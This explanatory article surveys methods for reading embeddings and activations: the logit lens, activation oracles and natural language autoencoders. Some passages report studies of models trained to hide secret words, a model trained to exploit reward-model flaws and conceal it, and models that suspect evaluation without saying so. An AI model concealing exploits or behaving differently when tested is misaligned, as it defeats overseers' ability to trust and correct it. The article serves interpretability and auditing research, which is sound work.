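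As with the noise test, rotating every embedding doesn't change Vec2Text's recovery rate if the inverter's first weights are adjusted to match, so the rate can't show whether the coordinates are readable. The rate also doesn't depend on which properties a classifier uses, since the test uses no classifier. A researcher studying an encoder usually has the text already, so even perfect recovery would tell them nothing new about how the encoder represents it.

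### Reading an embedding through the output vocabulary

The logit lens can translate a language model's embedding into text by multiplying it by the model's output matrix, W_U, and listing the tokens with the highest scores. Unlike the Jacobian lens, the logit lens doesn't need any later layers.

*Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tried this with embeddings from Qwen, Llama and Mistral models. The top tokens were mostly common words that had little to do with the text. One reason may be that a language model learns to predict the next token, and common words are fairly likely after almost any text. Embeddings of unrelated texts would then share a large component that points towards those words.

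To find this component, Wu and colleagues worked backwards from p, the frequencies of tokens in a large collection of text, to a vector that would predict those frequencies:

average vector = log(p) W_U⁺

Here W_U⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the output matrix, which reverses the matrix's effect as closely as possible. They then split the space into perpendicular directions, ordered by how strongly the output matrix amplifies each one. They deleted each direction from the average vector in turn and measured how much the scores of the 100 most common tokens changed. Deleting the directions that the matrix amplifies most and least changed the scores much more than deleting those in between.

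The EmbedFilter method removes the directions at both ends from every embedding. It needs no training and improved scores on MTEB, a standard collection of embedding tasks, by up to 14.1%. The filtered embeddings can also be stored as shorter vectors without changing the similarities between them, because the remaining directions are at right angles to each other.

The gain is good evidence that the deleted directions made texts harder to compare, but it isn't evidence that the tokens at the top of the filtered list describe the text correctly. To test readability, researchers could ask people to match lists of tokens to texts. The results come from language models used as encoders without further training, so an encoder trained to produce embeddings might behave differently.

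### Putting questions to an activation

The reader of a list of tokens has to work out how they are related. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer, in sentences, questions about an activation. It is usually a copy of the model under study with a small set of extra weights. The researcher inserts the activation where the vector for a word would go and adds a question, such as whether the model believes it is being tested.

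In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles for four language models on about a million examples each. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), the standard training material combines conversations about activations, yes/no classification, and predicting the text that comes before or after the activations. Training the oracle for a model with 8 billion weights took only ten hours on one high-end processor.

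The answers are often hard to use. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that about half of the free-text answers in a test on safety tasks were too generic to check. It also describes reducing invented answers by asking several times and keeping an answer only if enough attempts agree. The order of the options in a question can also affect the answer. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the researchers asked whether a model believed it was "in evaluation or in deployment", then swapped the two options and averaged the results.

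An oracle can also fail to report information that is plainly present in the activations. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained copies of the language model Qwen3-8B to play a guessing game. Each copy had a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", and gave hints without saying it. Bersia and Gaintseva then trained an oracle on each copy's activations, expecting it to specialize in that copy. They compared it with an oracle trained on the original model and with oracles trained on copies that had other secrets. The table gives the results for the hint-giving copies trained only on the game.

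| Oracle's training | Named the secret word (%) | Named it or something close (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94 | 99 |
| Copies with other secret words | 71 | 86 |
| Copies with the same secret word | 35 | 51 |

The supposedly specialized oracle did worst, even though probes could still detect the secret word inside it. The information had therefore reached the oracle but was lost before it answered. A likely reason is that the secret was present in every activation the oracle trained on. Because the secret never changed, it couldn't help predict which answer was right, so training may have taught the oracle to ignore it.

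The differences were smaller for copies trained to refuse questions about the secret, and all the oracles did worse on these copies. Bersia and Gaintseva point out that their near-perfect probes on the copies' own activations may have detected which copy an activation came from instead of the concept. Even so, an oracle's failure to mention a property is weak evidence that the property is absent.

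### Descriptions good enough to rebuild the vector

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers, and nobody knows the right answer for most of what an activation encodes. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this requirement. Their method, published by Anthropic in May 2026, resembles a sparse autoencoder with English in place of the list of features. A *verbalizer* turns an activation h into a description z of a few short paragraphs. A *reconstructor*, which sees only the description, tries to rebuild the activation. Both start as copies of the model under study, and training minimises the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt vector:

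loss = average of ‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

The team reports the result as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. Suppose guessing h̄ every time gives an average squared error of 0.5. If the descriptions reduce the error to 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

The loss doesn't require readable English, and in some early runs the descriptions turned into garbled text even as the reconstruction improved. The team therefore first trains both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. It then penalises the verbalizer for drifting away from the style of those summaries. After the main training, the FVE reached 0.6 to 0.8.

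An FVE of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, and that part may be important. In the Jacobian lens experiments, the directions that changed a model's answers accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance. A description could leave out something of that size and still get a high score.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the method on three Claude models in five settings where they knew some of what the activation should encode. The descriptions became more informative with training in every setting, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification task, accuracy rose from 83% to 86%.

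Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only a little, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words rather than in a private code developed by the two models.

Many of the verbalizer's individual claims were false, however, and the share of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Given a text about Korean history, it named a historical chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that appeared at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The team advises reading the descriptions for themes.

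The descriptions can help explain puzzling behavior. In testing, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered an English prompt in another language. In one case the answer was in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker well before it began to answer. The word "vodka" in the prompt does not seem to have been the cue, because the references to Russian began before that word and the model still answered in Russian when the team replaced it with "champagne".

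The team found the same pattern in transcripts that switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and then found such examples in the data. The descriptions led to a prediction that could have failed, which is strong evidence that they were useful.

### Identifying without explaining

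Anthropic's public announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, presents it as a way of understanding what Claude "thinks but doesn't say". In October 2026, Šekrst and Geld objected in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the training can't support such a claim. Their argument is philosophical and relies mainly on a different reading of Anthropic's results, and they report no new measurements to support it.

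A description might say that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The list of words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right vector. In that case, deleting the part about softening bad news would leave the score unchanged. Replacing it with a false account, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only to the extent that the new wording changed the rebuilt vector. A description can therefore score well by identifying the activation, even if it is wrong about what the activation does.

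In one of Anthropic's experiments, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims from the descriptions one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones, which suggests that the reconstructor is partly sensitive to whether a claim is true. But deleting a false claim on a related subject did more damage than deleting a false claim on an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld argue that if the damage measured truth, it would be the same for both kinds of false claim, and that a measure of closeness would produce exactly the order observed. They add that all the deleted claims were about the input text, so the experiment didn't test any claims about what the model was doing.

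Evidence for those claims has to come from interventions. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", the team changed the rabbit-related words in the description to mouse-related ones. They converted both descriptions back into vectors and added the difference to the activation. The model's rhyme changed as intended about half the time. In another test, the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, but the user asked for an odd one. The model usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and adjusting the activation in the same way made odd answers much more common. Šekrst and Geld accept that this connects the activation to the choice, but they point out that the activation could be a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output.

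The disagreement matters most when the description can't be checked independently. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested without saying so. They took 50 tokens from each response and flagged the response if the description of any of them mentioned a test. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. They also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. Making the test prompts more realistic generally lowered the rate of flagged responses.

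Šekrst and Geld object that an activation that only registered an artificial-looking prompt would behave the same way. Another result is partial evidence against this objection. Anthropic's team built a direction by comparing a prompt stating that the model was being tested with a matched prompt that didn't. Moving activations along this direction raised the rate of flagged responses, and moving them the other way lowered it. This links the descriptions to the idea of a test, not only to artificial wording, but it can't show that the model *believes* it is being tested. The team also cautions that a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believes this 20% of the time.

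### Reading or guessing

All of these describers are language models, so they have learned which texts are likely. Suppose an activation encodes only that a sentence is about a famous landmark in Paris. If 70% of such sentences are about the Eiffel Tower, a describer that always names the Eiffel Tower will be right 70% of the time, even though the activation doesn't distinguish the Eiffel Tower from the Louvre. Testing the describer on sentences about the Louvre would show that it is guessing.

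Inversion has the same problem in principle. Elaasar and Lopes suggest that stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of" may have made the health instructions easier to recover. But an inverter can embed its guess and compare the result with the target. If the two match, the guess is almost certainly right, wherever it came from. Unpredictable text is also a useful test. Seputis and colleagues tried passwords on the inverter that Morris and colleagues had released for ada-002. It recovered 36% of the easy ones and 4% of the hard ones, for which knowledge of ordinary language would help little.

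Descriptions are harder to check, because many descriptions can fit one activation. An oracle can also reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and give an answer that anyone who had read the text could give. *Building Better Activation Oracles* calls this the text-inversion confound. A fair comparison would give the text to another language model and ask it the same question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a model with the full input would probably score highly on all five of their tests, so they use those tests only to compare autoencoders with each other. Asking an oracle several times doesn't solve the problem either, because an oracle that strongly favors one guess will repeat it each time.

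A description may also include information from the describer's own training that is not in the vector. In one Anthropic experiment, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 was trained on invented documents about an Oxford study of flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. It was then trained to exploit those flaws and hide that it was doing so. Some descriptions of its activations named the study, although the autoencoder's training texts never mentioned it. But the describer had started as a copy of the same model, so it could have filled in the name from its earlier training when the activation contained only a hint of it. This may not matter to an auditor looking for the cause of a problem, but a researcher studying what the activation encodes would need a describer that had never been trained on information about the study.

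In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to hide a secret word. They used autoencoders trained on the original versions of those models, which had never learned the secrets. They subtracted the original model's activation from the altered model's and had the autoencoder's verbalizer describe the difference. For most of the models, the description named the secret word. The most informative activations came from tokens before the user's prompt, where the text is the same whatever the secret is. Because that text gives no clue to the secret and the verbalizer had never learned it, the word must have come from the activations.

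They also tested arithmetic on activations, in the style of "king" minus "man" plus "woman". The descriptions included the expected word 80% to 87% of the time and hardly ever mentioned the subtracted word. The verbalizer might get "Italy" from "Rome" alone, so they also looked only at cases where the single word's activation never produced the answer, and the rate was still 77% to 82%. The verbalizer may still have detected "Rome" and "country" separately and inferred "Italy" itself.

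Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer is a black box that may infer more than the activation encodes, and that there is no way to tell which part of the activation led to which part of the description. Each autoencoder also reads only one layer, and the choice of layer can determine whether a description includes a given piece of information. In the experiment with the invented Oxford study, descriptions from just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models, while those from two thirds of the way through did not. Some information may also be impossible to put into words.

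The method also takes a lot of computation. Training on a model with 27 billion weights took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, and describing each activation takes about 500 tokens.

The verbalizer and reconstructor start as copies of a language model that can already write, but many encoders produce only vectors. To use the method on a finished text embedding, a researcher would have to train a separate language model to read the encoder's vectors, as Morris and colleagues did for Vec2Text.
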